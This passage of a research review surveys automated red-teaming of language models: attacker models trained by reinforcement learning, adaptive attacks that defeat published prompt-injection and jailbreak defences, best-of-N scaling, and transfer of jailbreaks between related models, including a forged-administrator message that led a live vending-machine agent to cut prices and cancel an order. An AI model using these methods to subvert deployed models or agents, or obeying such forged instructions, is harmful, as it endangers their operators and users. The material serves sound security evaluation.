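A second experiment better isolates the effect of training. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent, built on GPT-5.4 mini, leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. Both had the same tools, could choose which task to attack next and could carry lessons between tasks. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. A test with only easy tasks would therefore have shown little difference between them.

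GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message forged to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is only one system, but another company, Andon Labs, built it, and GPT-Red had incomplete information about how it worked.

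### What training adds to a small model

GPT-Red began as a frontier model, so its results don't show how much training alone could improve a weak one. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a method they call DialTree. They first fine-tuned it on 397 example conversations to make it refuse less often and teach it the output format. They then trained it on 500 harmful requests against a single fixed target, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

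In DialTree, the attacker writes four candidate messages at each turn and continues the conversation from each, for up to five turns. The method drops malformed or off-topic branches and limits how many continue. A classifier then checks whether the target gave a harmful answer at any point in each remaining branch. Since many branches share the same beginning, comparing them helps show which next message changed the outcome.

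At first, this training damaged the attacker. Around 60% of the early conversations failed, and the updates penalised everything in them, including the markers that separated the attacker's planning from its message. The share of malformed outputs rose from almost zero to over 70%. Guo and colleagues fixed this by exempting the markers from penalties.

The trained attacker then had one conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 HarmBench behaviours. Its ASR averaged 81.5% across 12 targets, including 86% against GPT-4o, 75% against Grok 4 and 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The lowest was 53.5%, against OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B. The best of the eight other methods averaged about 37%. One of them, Jailbreak-R1, was also trained with reinforcement learning and averaged only about 15%, so rewarding an attacker for successful attacks doesn't guarantee that it becomes a strong one.

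The result against Claude 4 Sonnet is especially surprising because the much larger reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study almost never broke it. Some of the difference arises because that study used different requests and a stricter definition of success.

Bullwinkel and colleagues provide a more direct before-and-after comparison. They used their method, AdvGRPO, to train Qwen models against GPT-4.1, first with single messages and then, for some attackers, in conversations of up to five turns. The table gives each attacker's ASR against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench before and after training, with the same attack instructions both times. For one of the models, they also tested a version without refusals.

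| Attacker model | Original model | Refusals removed | Trained to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 29.0% | not tested | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, up to five turns | 37.0% | not tested | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one message | 33.0% | 25.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, up to five turns | 60.0% | 55.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one message | 0.5% | not tested | 71.0% |

Qwen3.5-9B probably improved largely because it became more willing to attack. Reasoning models like it often recognised that the task was adversarial and censored themselves, but it had mostly stopped doing this after about ten training steps.

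Willingness can't explain the gain for Qwen2.5-14B, because removing its refusals did not improve it at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that an uncensored model doesn't automatically know how to exploit a target's weaknesses and has to learn. Results for an uncensored GPT-4o support this. It reached only 11.5% in conversations of up to five turns, or 35.5% with the Crescendo method, while the trained Qwen2.5-7B, a far less capable model, reached 84.5%.

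Training also narrowed the gap between small and large attackers. In conversations, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen led the 7-billion-parameter one by 23 percentage points before training and 6.5 points after. SEMA, another training method in the same comparison, brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 80.5% and a 14-billion-parameter model to 84.5%. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since neither attacker can exceed 100%. Measured in odds, the larger Qwen's advantage fell only from about 2.6 times to 1.9 times. General capability still helped after training, but much less than the training itself did.

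### Do the skills carry over to new goals?

Most of these attackers were trained on the same kind of request they were tested on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B on one set of goals and tested it on another, chosen to include goals that ordinary safety data covers poorly. Its ASR rose from 33.89% to 85% on new prompts for the training goals, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on the unseen goals.

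The odds of success rose 11-fold on familiar goals and 1.6-fold on new ones. Another version of the attacker did somewhat better on the new goals, at 37.8%. On some new goals, success peaked after an early pass through the training data and then declined, which Padmakumar and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the training goals.

The true difference may be smaller. A language model judged the familiar goals, while fixed detection programs, which can miss unusual successes, judged the new ones. For some new goals, the process that generated the attacker's instructions also changed the goal so much that the detector didn't check for what the attacker was pursuing. Both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero on those goals, which lowers the averages and hides any improvement.

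Yin and colleagues' attacker lost less when its tasks changed. It trained only on tasks involving GitHub, a code-sharing site, and against Terra it reached 58.3% on those tasks, 45.0% on everyday tasks and 31.7% on shopping tasks. The overall figure, also 45.0%, includes the GitHub tasks it trained on. But its goal in every domain was to make an agent carry out a planted instruction, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues' new goals called for different kinds of harm.

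### Do they carry over to new targets?

DialTree's attacker was trained against only one small Llama model, but it also jailbroke Claude and Grok. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker, trained against GPT-4.1, succeeded on 82% to 92.5% of requests against three models that weren't used in its training. Those three were small open models, though, and probably easier to jailbreak than GPT-4.1.

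When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker without also training the defender, it did better against that defender but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on a narrow set of tricks. They give no figures. This need not contradict the DialTree result, because an attacker can do well against new targets and still do worse than one trained through self-play, and Guo and colleagues had no self-play version for comparison. The results may also differ because Guo and colleagues' attacker wrote jailbreaks, for which a general style of persuasion may work on many models, while Wallace and colleagues mainly trained theirs for prompt injection against defenders that had already learned to resist it.

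Yin and colleagues' attacker is the most informative case because they tested it on a new target both before and after training it against that target. It broke Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 within ten attempts in 35.5% of cases before this training and in 82.3% after. Much of its skill transferred to a new developer's model, but more than half of its final success rate came from practice on that model. A tester who uses a ready-made trained attacker could therefore still greatly overestimate a new model's robustness.

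GPT-Red appears to have learned how to look for a particular target's weaknesses. In an early experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and found that attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the other eight. These attacks can still come from a very general skill, if the attacker can find a new one for each model. Training against a single defender, even in self-play, tended to produce an attacker with a narrow class of tricks, while a varied group of defenders made it more useful to examine each one.

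### Attackers that repeat themselves

This training often produces narrow attackers. If one trick succeeds more often than the rest, GRPO makes the attacker more likely to use it, so it appears more often in the next group and earns still more reward. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured this narrowing by counting how many attacks began with the same common opening. Late in training, the share was between 83% and 88% in self-play against one learning defender and between 80% and 92% against a fixed defender, so self-play made little difference.

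The defender may have had too little training. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a set-up in which the attacker had two updates for each defender update, and each defender update lasted only about a dozen steps. Well over half of the attacks still succeeded late in training, so training put little pressure on the attacker to find different attacks.

Rewarding unusual wording doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an attacker can rephrase the same trick. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that encourage more varied word choice. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides attacks into 120 categories, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and gives extra reward for attacks in categories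 the attacker has rarely used. The paper reports that its attacker covered a broader range of strategies than attackers from earlier co-training methods. However, the attacker has to label its own attacks, so a mislabelled attack could also earn the extra reward.

A narrow attacker can achieve a high average attack success rate (ASR) while leaving most of a target's weaknesses untested. If a developer trains a new model to resist the attacker's most common opening, the ASR may fall sharply even though the model remains vulnerable to other attacks.

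### Can a benchmark score stand in for attacker strength?

Panfilov and colleagues found that exam scores correlated with attack success among attackers that had all been prepared the same way. The correlation doesn't hold across attackers with different training. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, and Wallace and colleagues mixed ordinary tasks into its training to preserve its general abilities, so the two models would probably get similar exam scores. But GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than GPT-5.5.

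Training multiplied Qwen2.5-14B's odds of success with single messages by about eight. Under the capability-gap formula's stated median slope, an untrained attacker that scores 0.50 on MMLU-Pro would have to reach about 0.77 to gain as much. The slope comes from different attack methods and targets, so the comparison is only approximate, but a few hundred steps of training can evidently help an attacker as much as a large rise in general capability.

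A developer who tests a model with an untrained frontier attacker may therefore underestimate what someone could do with a small open model and a training budget. To measure an attacker's strength, the developer has to run it against a fixed set of targets, including some it wasn't trained against, and with goals it wasn't trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker would look strong at 85% or mediocre at 29%, depending on which goals the test included.

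## How much do adaptation and a larger budget change the score?

An attacker can get stronger without further training if its operator adapts it to the defence or gives it more attempts. Either change can raise the ASR from almost zero to more than half, and published comparisons often make both at once.

Research on image classifiers first showed that adaptation matters. Researchers repeatedly published defences that withstood known attacks, and others, including Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, then broke those defences by adjusting the attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, an ensemble of different attacks that need no tuning, which became a standard minimum test for new defences.

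Nasr and colleagues argue that defences for language models are now tested less well than image classifiers were a decade ago. Developers mostly reuse old lists of attack prompts, or run general-purpose attacks with small budgets and without adapting them to the defence.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of four kinds. The first kind changes the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The second kind trains the model on known attacks, and the third adds a separate classifier that filters inputs or outputs. The fourth relies on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON, for example, runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, planted instructions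 probably caused them.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to do best. One method used gradients. Another trained a language model by reinforcement learning and gave it the part of the paper that explained how the defence worked. A third was an evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks and another model scored the results. The search used up to 800 queries. Over 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

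Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers exceeded 90% against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which alters a model's internal activity to interrupt harmful answers, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests.

The table compares the search with a static attack, a single template from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in an agent's tasks.

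| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
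| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini. A developer who relied on the template would conclude that the model needed no defence and that all seven defences were equally good. The search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios and against the defended versions in 47% to 81%, depending on the defence. The Protect AI figures leave out some scenarios that the filter made impossible. PIGuard was the strongest defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

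Adaptation accounts for only part of the difference between the static and search columns, because the search also had far more attempts and a frontier model to write them. Results for MELON on another model, Llama-3.3 70B, help separate these effects. The static template succeeded in 23% of scenarios, a search given no information about MELON in 76%, and a search given a full description of it in 95%. Adding the description multiplied the odds of success by about six, but moving from the template to the uninformed search added more percentage points (53, compared with 19).

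Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of adaptation more cleanly in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They put a filter in front of ten open models to reject text with too many unusual word combinations, and set it to let 99.9% of ordinary text through. The filter blocked nearly all the prompts from the original versions of GCG and PRS, an attack based on random search. But when the researchers restricted both attacks to text that the filter would accept, PRS still had an average success rate of 82%, compared with 89% without the filter, and GCG fell only from 28% to 24%.

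### People against programs

Human attackers adapt without being programmed to. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through an ordinary chat window. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, and each tester had 30 minutes and couldn't see the others' attempts. They succeeded on between 52% and 88% of the behaviours, depending on the defence. On the three defences where the researchers could also run six automated attacks, the testers' success rate was between 20 and 65 percentage points higher than that of all six attacks combined.

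Li and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because their human testers could use several turns, while the automated attacks had only one. The study therefore can't separate the effect of human skill from the effect of extra turns.

Automated attackers have since caught up in some settings. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time in conversations of up to five turns, compared with 35% in a single turn. GPT-Red later outperformed human testers on prompt-injection scenarios fixed in advance.

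People still did better than the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition. They broke all 29 scenarios that were given to both, while the search broke 69%. Much of this advantage came from the number of people. A scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

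*MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly warns that a multi-turn attack may score higher simply because it has a larger search budget. AutoAdv's figures show how large this effect could be. If five independent single-turn attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.65^5 = 88% of cases, slightly more than the 86% for five turns of conversation. Requests differ in difficulty, so five real attempts would do worse than 88%, but a tester would have to run them to find out how much the conversation itself adds.

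### The same ASR@1 can hide very different targets

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives very different results depending on how p, the chance of success per attempt, varies between requests. Suppose two targets both have an ASR@1 of 1%. On target A, every request has a 1% chance on each attempt. On target B, 1% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request | Target A | Target B |
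|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |

A single-attempt test can't tell these targets apart, although a persistent attacker would get almost everything from A and almost nothing more from B.

Real defences can differ in much the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests against the open model Gemma-2-9B. One defence, SAGE, instructs the target to assess each request before answering, and it stopped 99.8% of the attempts. A separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet SAGE's 20 or so failures were spread across 12 requests, while the classifier's roughly 440 all fell on 10. SAGE's failures are probably more spread out because the target generates the safety verdict along with its answer, so each new attempt gives the attacker another chance at a different verdict.

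ASR@k also assumes that the attempts differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own experiments had sent the same prompt 100 times to a target whose random sampling they had turned off, so the 100 attempts amounted to one. They recommend counting the target's distinct responses, which would have revealed the problem at once.

### Why success follows a power law

Most sets of requests fall between A and B, with some easy requests, some hard ones and a few that almost never succeed. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how the ASR on such a mix changes over a very wide range of budgets. Their attack makes random superficial changes to a request, such as unusual capitalisation, and sends new versions until one works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The attack reached 41% with 100 altered versions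 and 78% with 10,000.

That rise is much slower than it would be if every request had the same chance per attempt, and for most models it followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two Claude figures imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. On that curve, the ASR would be about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

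The chance that any one request survives k attempts is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This shrinks exponentially with k, but the average across requests can fall much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the spread of p across requests. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average share of requests that survive is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which equals 1/(k + 1). So 10% survive 9 attempts and 1% survive 99. Requests with a high p tend to fail early, and after k attempts most of the survivors have a p below roughly 1/k. The average therefore falls only about as fast as the share of requests with a p that low.

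Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), then −log(ASR@k) falls in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the results implies this concentration of hard requests near p = 0. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an ASR that rose faster than a power law. This is consistent with the explanation, because Hughes and colleagues' attack broke the model on every request within the budget, so it had no such concentration of hard requests.

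### Predicting a large budget from a small one

A regular curve lets a tester estimate the effect of a budget that would cost too much to run. Hughes and colleagues predicted the ASR at the largest budgets from the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, needed only 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000 with an average error below 2 points. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the spread of p. One of its parameters, α, then determines how fast the remaining requests fall:

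1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose two targets both have an ASR of 50% at 100 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the formula gives 80% for a target with α = 0.4 but only 60% for one with α = 0.1. The ranking of attacks can also change with the budget. Feng and colleagues found that against GPT-4.1-mini, random text variations did worse than the ADV-LLM attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

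Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a true power law. In Biroli's model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so b slowly increases with the number of attempts. A forecast with a constant b would then underestimate how successful attacks are at very large budgets. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the models that were easiest to break. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, so the results may not apply to text attacks on frontier models.

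The size of the test set also matters. Any finite list contains a hardest request, and once the budget is large enough to break that one, the attacker's remaining failures decrease exponentially. Biroli argues that this could explain an apparent switch to exponential growth reported by other researchers. A forecast based on a benchmark's 159 requests, the number Hughes and colleagues used, can therefore be wrong for the much larger range of requests people might make.

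Large budgets also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will report a false success for about 10% of requests after 100 attempts and for nearly all of them after 10,000. Because of this, Hughes and colleagues reviewed every apparent jailbreak by hand. Their attack stopped at the first answer the judge flagged, so a false positive also ended the search on that request. This made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off too early.

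### Learning from each attempt

Random variations don't use the target's replies. Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with sequential ones, in which the attacker model saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both used the same attacker model, with no special training for attack, against the same GPT-5-series target. With the same number of calls to the target, the attacker with feedback had a higher ASR, and its lead grew as the number of calls increased.

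Longer sequences don't always help, as PAIR's repetitive long conversations showed. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs. They expect several separate runs to find more. A tester could therefore get a different score from the same attacker by dividing the 800 queries into eight runs of 100.

### When the defender spends more too

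Developers can also use compute for defence. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied both attack and defence with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of these models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, where a wrong label is an unambiguous success for the attacker. The main attacker was GCG, which searched for a short string that would change the label. In each round of adversarial training, they added 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool, then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples.

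Larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. More attack compute steadily raised the attack success rate, both before and after adversarial training. Adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training. On several tasks, five rounds cut that attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

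Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute the attacker needs to keep its ASR at 2% as the defender trains for longer. If attacker compute is plotted against defender compute on logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 means that the attacker must double its compute whenever the defender does. The slopes were all below 1, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much.

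Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, even when both sides' compute was measured relative to the compute used in pretraining. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But the slope describes only how compute requirements grow. The totals also depend on how often someone attacks, because the attacker uses compute on every new example, while the developer uses it once per round of training. The evidence also comes mostly from classifiers, and chatbots may behave differently. In the one test that involved harmful requests to chat models, the researchers did no adversarial training of their own.

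Howe and colleagues also changed the attack after training and found that models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. The models had more trouble when GCG put its string somewhere other than the end of the text. Larger models kept most of their protection when the string came 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning. This simple adaptation therefore removed much of the protection gained from the developer's extra compute.

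### What a fair comparison has to fix

Results for Circuit Breakers show how much these choices can change a single defence's score. Li et al., Hughes et al. and Nasr et al. all attacked it with HarmBench requests.

| Attacker | Budget per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Six automated attacks combined | each attack's default settings | 8.3% |
| Experienced human testers | up to three people, 30 minutes each | 51.7% |
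| Random variations of the request | 10,000 attempts | 52% |
| Attacker trained against the defence | sessions of five attempts, 32 per request | 100% |

Measured robustness ranges from about 92% to zero. The studies selected different requests and judged success differently, which may explain some of the spread but probably not most of it. The human testers and the random variations look equally strong only because of the budgets the researchers happened to choose.

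To compare two targets or two attackers fairly, a tester has to fix the number of attempts and define what counts as one. A five-turn conversation could count as one attempt or five. An attacker that submits a single attack may have first tried dozens of drafts on the target, and those drafts should count as attempts too.

Attempts also differ in the resources they use. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 random variations to reach 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when they added many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour. Those prompts are much longer, so the extra tokens per attempt offset some of the saving. Wallace and colleagues used the attacker's tokens as the budget in one comparison. Boreiko and colleagues count the arithmetic operations needed to produce an attack, which doesn't depend on the hardware. Neither measure works for human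 attackers, because the main resource they use is time.

The attackers also need the same feedback. Nasr and colleagues gave their search each filter's confidence score, from which an attacker can see whether a failed attempt came close. An outsider who sees only a refusal would probably need more attempts. Access covers everything else the attacker can see or control, including the target's weights, its sampling settings and a description of the defence. A developer may reasonably grant more access than a real attacker would have, since defences rarely stay secret, but must then grant the same access to every target in the comparison.

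Even with all of this fixed, a score at one budget says little about another. For independent attempts, a tester can solve this by publishing the number of successes for each request. If s of M attempts succeeded, the chance that k of them, chosen at random, include a success is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Zhang and colleagues average this over all requests, which gives the ASR for every budget up to M from one set of attempts. The formula doesn't work for an attacker with feedback, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. In that case, the tester has to record when each success occurred and repeat the whole attack several times to see how much the result varies.

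## Do attacks carry over better between related models?

An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on attacks transferring from a source model, so a large budget doesn't help. Attackers who do have access may also prefer to reuse attacks from another model, since sending thousands of harmful requests could attract the provider's attention. Safety tests that reuse old lists of prompts also depend on transfer.

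If related models share weaknesses, the result of such a test depends on where the attacks came from. The evidence for better transfer is strong when models share weights, and much weaker when they only belong to the same series, like Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. (An attacker model that writes fresh prompts for a relative is a separate case, since it replays nothing.)

### Twenty models and ten thousand attacks

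Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how well jailbreaks transfer between 20 open chat models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 attack prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

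An attack's strength against a model is its average score over the ten answers. The attack succeeds if any answer scores at least 0.5. Ten answers were worth collecting because, for nearly one prompt in five, the scores included both a 0 and a 1, so a single answer could have made the attack look like either a success or a failure.

Instead of relying on family names, the researchers measured how similarly two models process ordinary text. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and updates them layer by layer. Angell and colleagues gave each model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden state at the end of each one, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest hidden states. Linking each instruction to its 100 nearest neighbours gives a graph with a million links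 per model, and the similarity of two models is the overlap of their graphs:

similarity = links in both graphs / links in either graph

If two models share 60 of their 100 neighbours on average, each also has 40 that the other lacks, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two models with unrelated neighbours would share about one in 100 by chance, for a similarity of about 0.005. The measure doesn't compare the two models' hidden states directly, so it works even when those states differ in length. It uses only harmless prompts so that refusals don't affect it.

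The transfer test measured how well an attack's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target model, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful attack was stronger on the source than every failed one.

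No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so a source could be a good guide even without high similarity. One likely reason is that some of the 33 strategies work well or badly against almost any model, which would raise the AUROC for every pair.

The AUROC doesn't measure how many attacks transfer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks are strong on the source model, and only the ten strongest of those work on the target. The AUROC is then 1, even though only about 3% of the strong attacks transferred.

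The link between similarity and transfer was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six models are that large, which gives 15 results, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The full set has 380 source-target pairs, which become 190 distinct results because the researchers averaged the two directions. They also chose the layer that predicted transfer best, so the correlation would probably be somewhat weaker on new models.

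A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that attacks based on a persona transferred far more often than attacks that hid the request in a cipher. It attributes this to natural language drawing on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. Capability may matter too, because a model that can't decode a cipher can't answer the request inside it.

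### Making two models more alike

Similar models might share weaknesses because of something else they have in common, such as their size. To test whether similarity itself is the cause, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar by distillation. They fine-tuned one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher, to 52,000 harmless instructions. Since fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training, they mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. The student then served as the source and the teacher as the target.

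They did this for three pairs of models from different families. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 neighbours in 100 to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. These increases are substantial, since similarities above 0.5 were rare among the original 20 models.

After distillation, attacks that were strong on the student also transferred better to the teacher in all three pairs, whatever cut-off the researchers used for a strong attack. This held for the fixed list of prompts and for new attacks that they optimised on the student.

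The experiment is good evidence of a causal link, but it leaves open another explanation. The transfer score averages over attacks that are strong on the student, and distillation changes which attacks those are. If the added refusals make the student harder to break, only exceptionally good attacks will pass the cut-off, and those would do better against any target. Distilling the same student from a third model and testing its attacks on the original target would help distinguish the two explanations. Transfer also didn't rise in step with similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

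Distillation within a family, such as from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a 3-billion-parameter one, had almost no effect on similarity. The researchers think a small model's capacity limits how closely it can match a larger one. They also note that the smaller models in a family are often already distilled from a larger one or trained on the same data. If so, these pairs gained most of their similarity before the experiment began.

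These results make it less useful for a developer to keep a model's weights secret. An attacker can collect harmless answers from a closed model, train an open one on them and develop attacks on the copy, without sending the provider any suspicious queries. It is less clear whether a company that trains on a rival's answers also takes on the rival's weaknesses, because the experiment only tested whether attacks that were strong on the student worked on the teacher, not the reverse.

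### Models fine-tuned from the same parent

A fine-tuned model is its parent's closest relative because it starts from the parent's weights. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned eight released chat models separately on each of five harmless datasets, two general, two for coding and one for mathematics. The 40 resulting models still refused nearly all harmful requests made directly.

The researchers then used GCG, the gradient-based search, to attack the descendants with 100 harmful requests. They ran the search separately on the descendant itself, on its parent, and on Llama-2-7B together with its relative Vicuna-7B. The table gives the average ASR over each parent's five descendants. For attacks developed on the parent, a request counts only if the attack worked on both parent and descendant.

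| Parent | Attacks made on the descendant | Attacks made on its parent | Attacks made on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

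Averaged over the eight parents, attacks made on the parent succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 50% for attacks made on the descendant. An attacker who has only the parent therefore succeeds a bit less than half as often as one who has the descendant's weights.

In the last column, the descendants of Llama-2-7B were by far the easiest to break, as expected, because Llama-2-7B was one of the two source models. The descendants of Llama-2-13B were the hardest, although their parent is in the same series as Llama-2-7B. The same attacks broke the descendants of Baichuan2, which comes from a different company, 22% of the time. The attacks did slightly better against the DeepSeek descendants than attacks made on the DeepSeek parent, perhaps because they had to work on two source models at once. Tan and colleagues found that the best single source was a descendant's own parent.

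The parent's advantage was smaller with a stronger attack designed to survive fine-tuning. This attack was tested on descendants trained on Alpaca, one of the general datasets. It succeeded 62% to 83% of the time when made on the parent, depending on the model, and still often more than 60% of the time when made on an unrelated model. The choice of unrelated model mattered a lot, since attacks made on Llama-2-13B averaged only about 37% success on other models' descendants.

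Further training didn't remove the inherited weaknesses. When the researchers followed the Alpaca fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training, the attacks' success rate fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. But most of the descendants had only one pass over a modest dataset, and heavier retraining by a company might make a model less like its parent. Hiding the parent's identity is unlikely to help much, because Tan and colleagues cite methods that can identify it with over 90% accuracy just by querying the descendant.

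### Can the parent's hidden states predict transfer?

Tan and colleagues also examined whether the parent's hidden states contain information about which attacks will transfer. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that separates hidden states with a flat boundary, to predict which GCG prompts would work on a descendant. They trained it on results from four descendants and tested it on the fifth. For Llama-2-7B, the probe was right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even when the fifth descendant was the only one trained on mathematics.

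They conclude that the parent's representations already determine much of what will transfer, before any fine-tuning. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. A prompt counted as transferable only if it worked on both the parent and the descendant, so the other group included prompts that had failed on the parent. The probe could classify many of those correctly by detecting that the attack had failed on the parent, without any information about transfer. Testing the probe only on prompts that worked on the parent would be more convincing.

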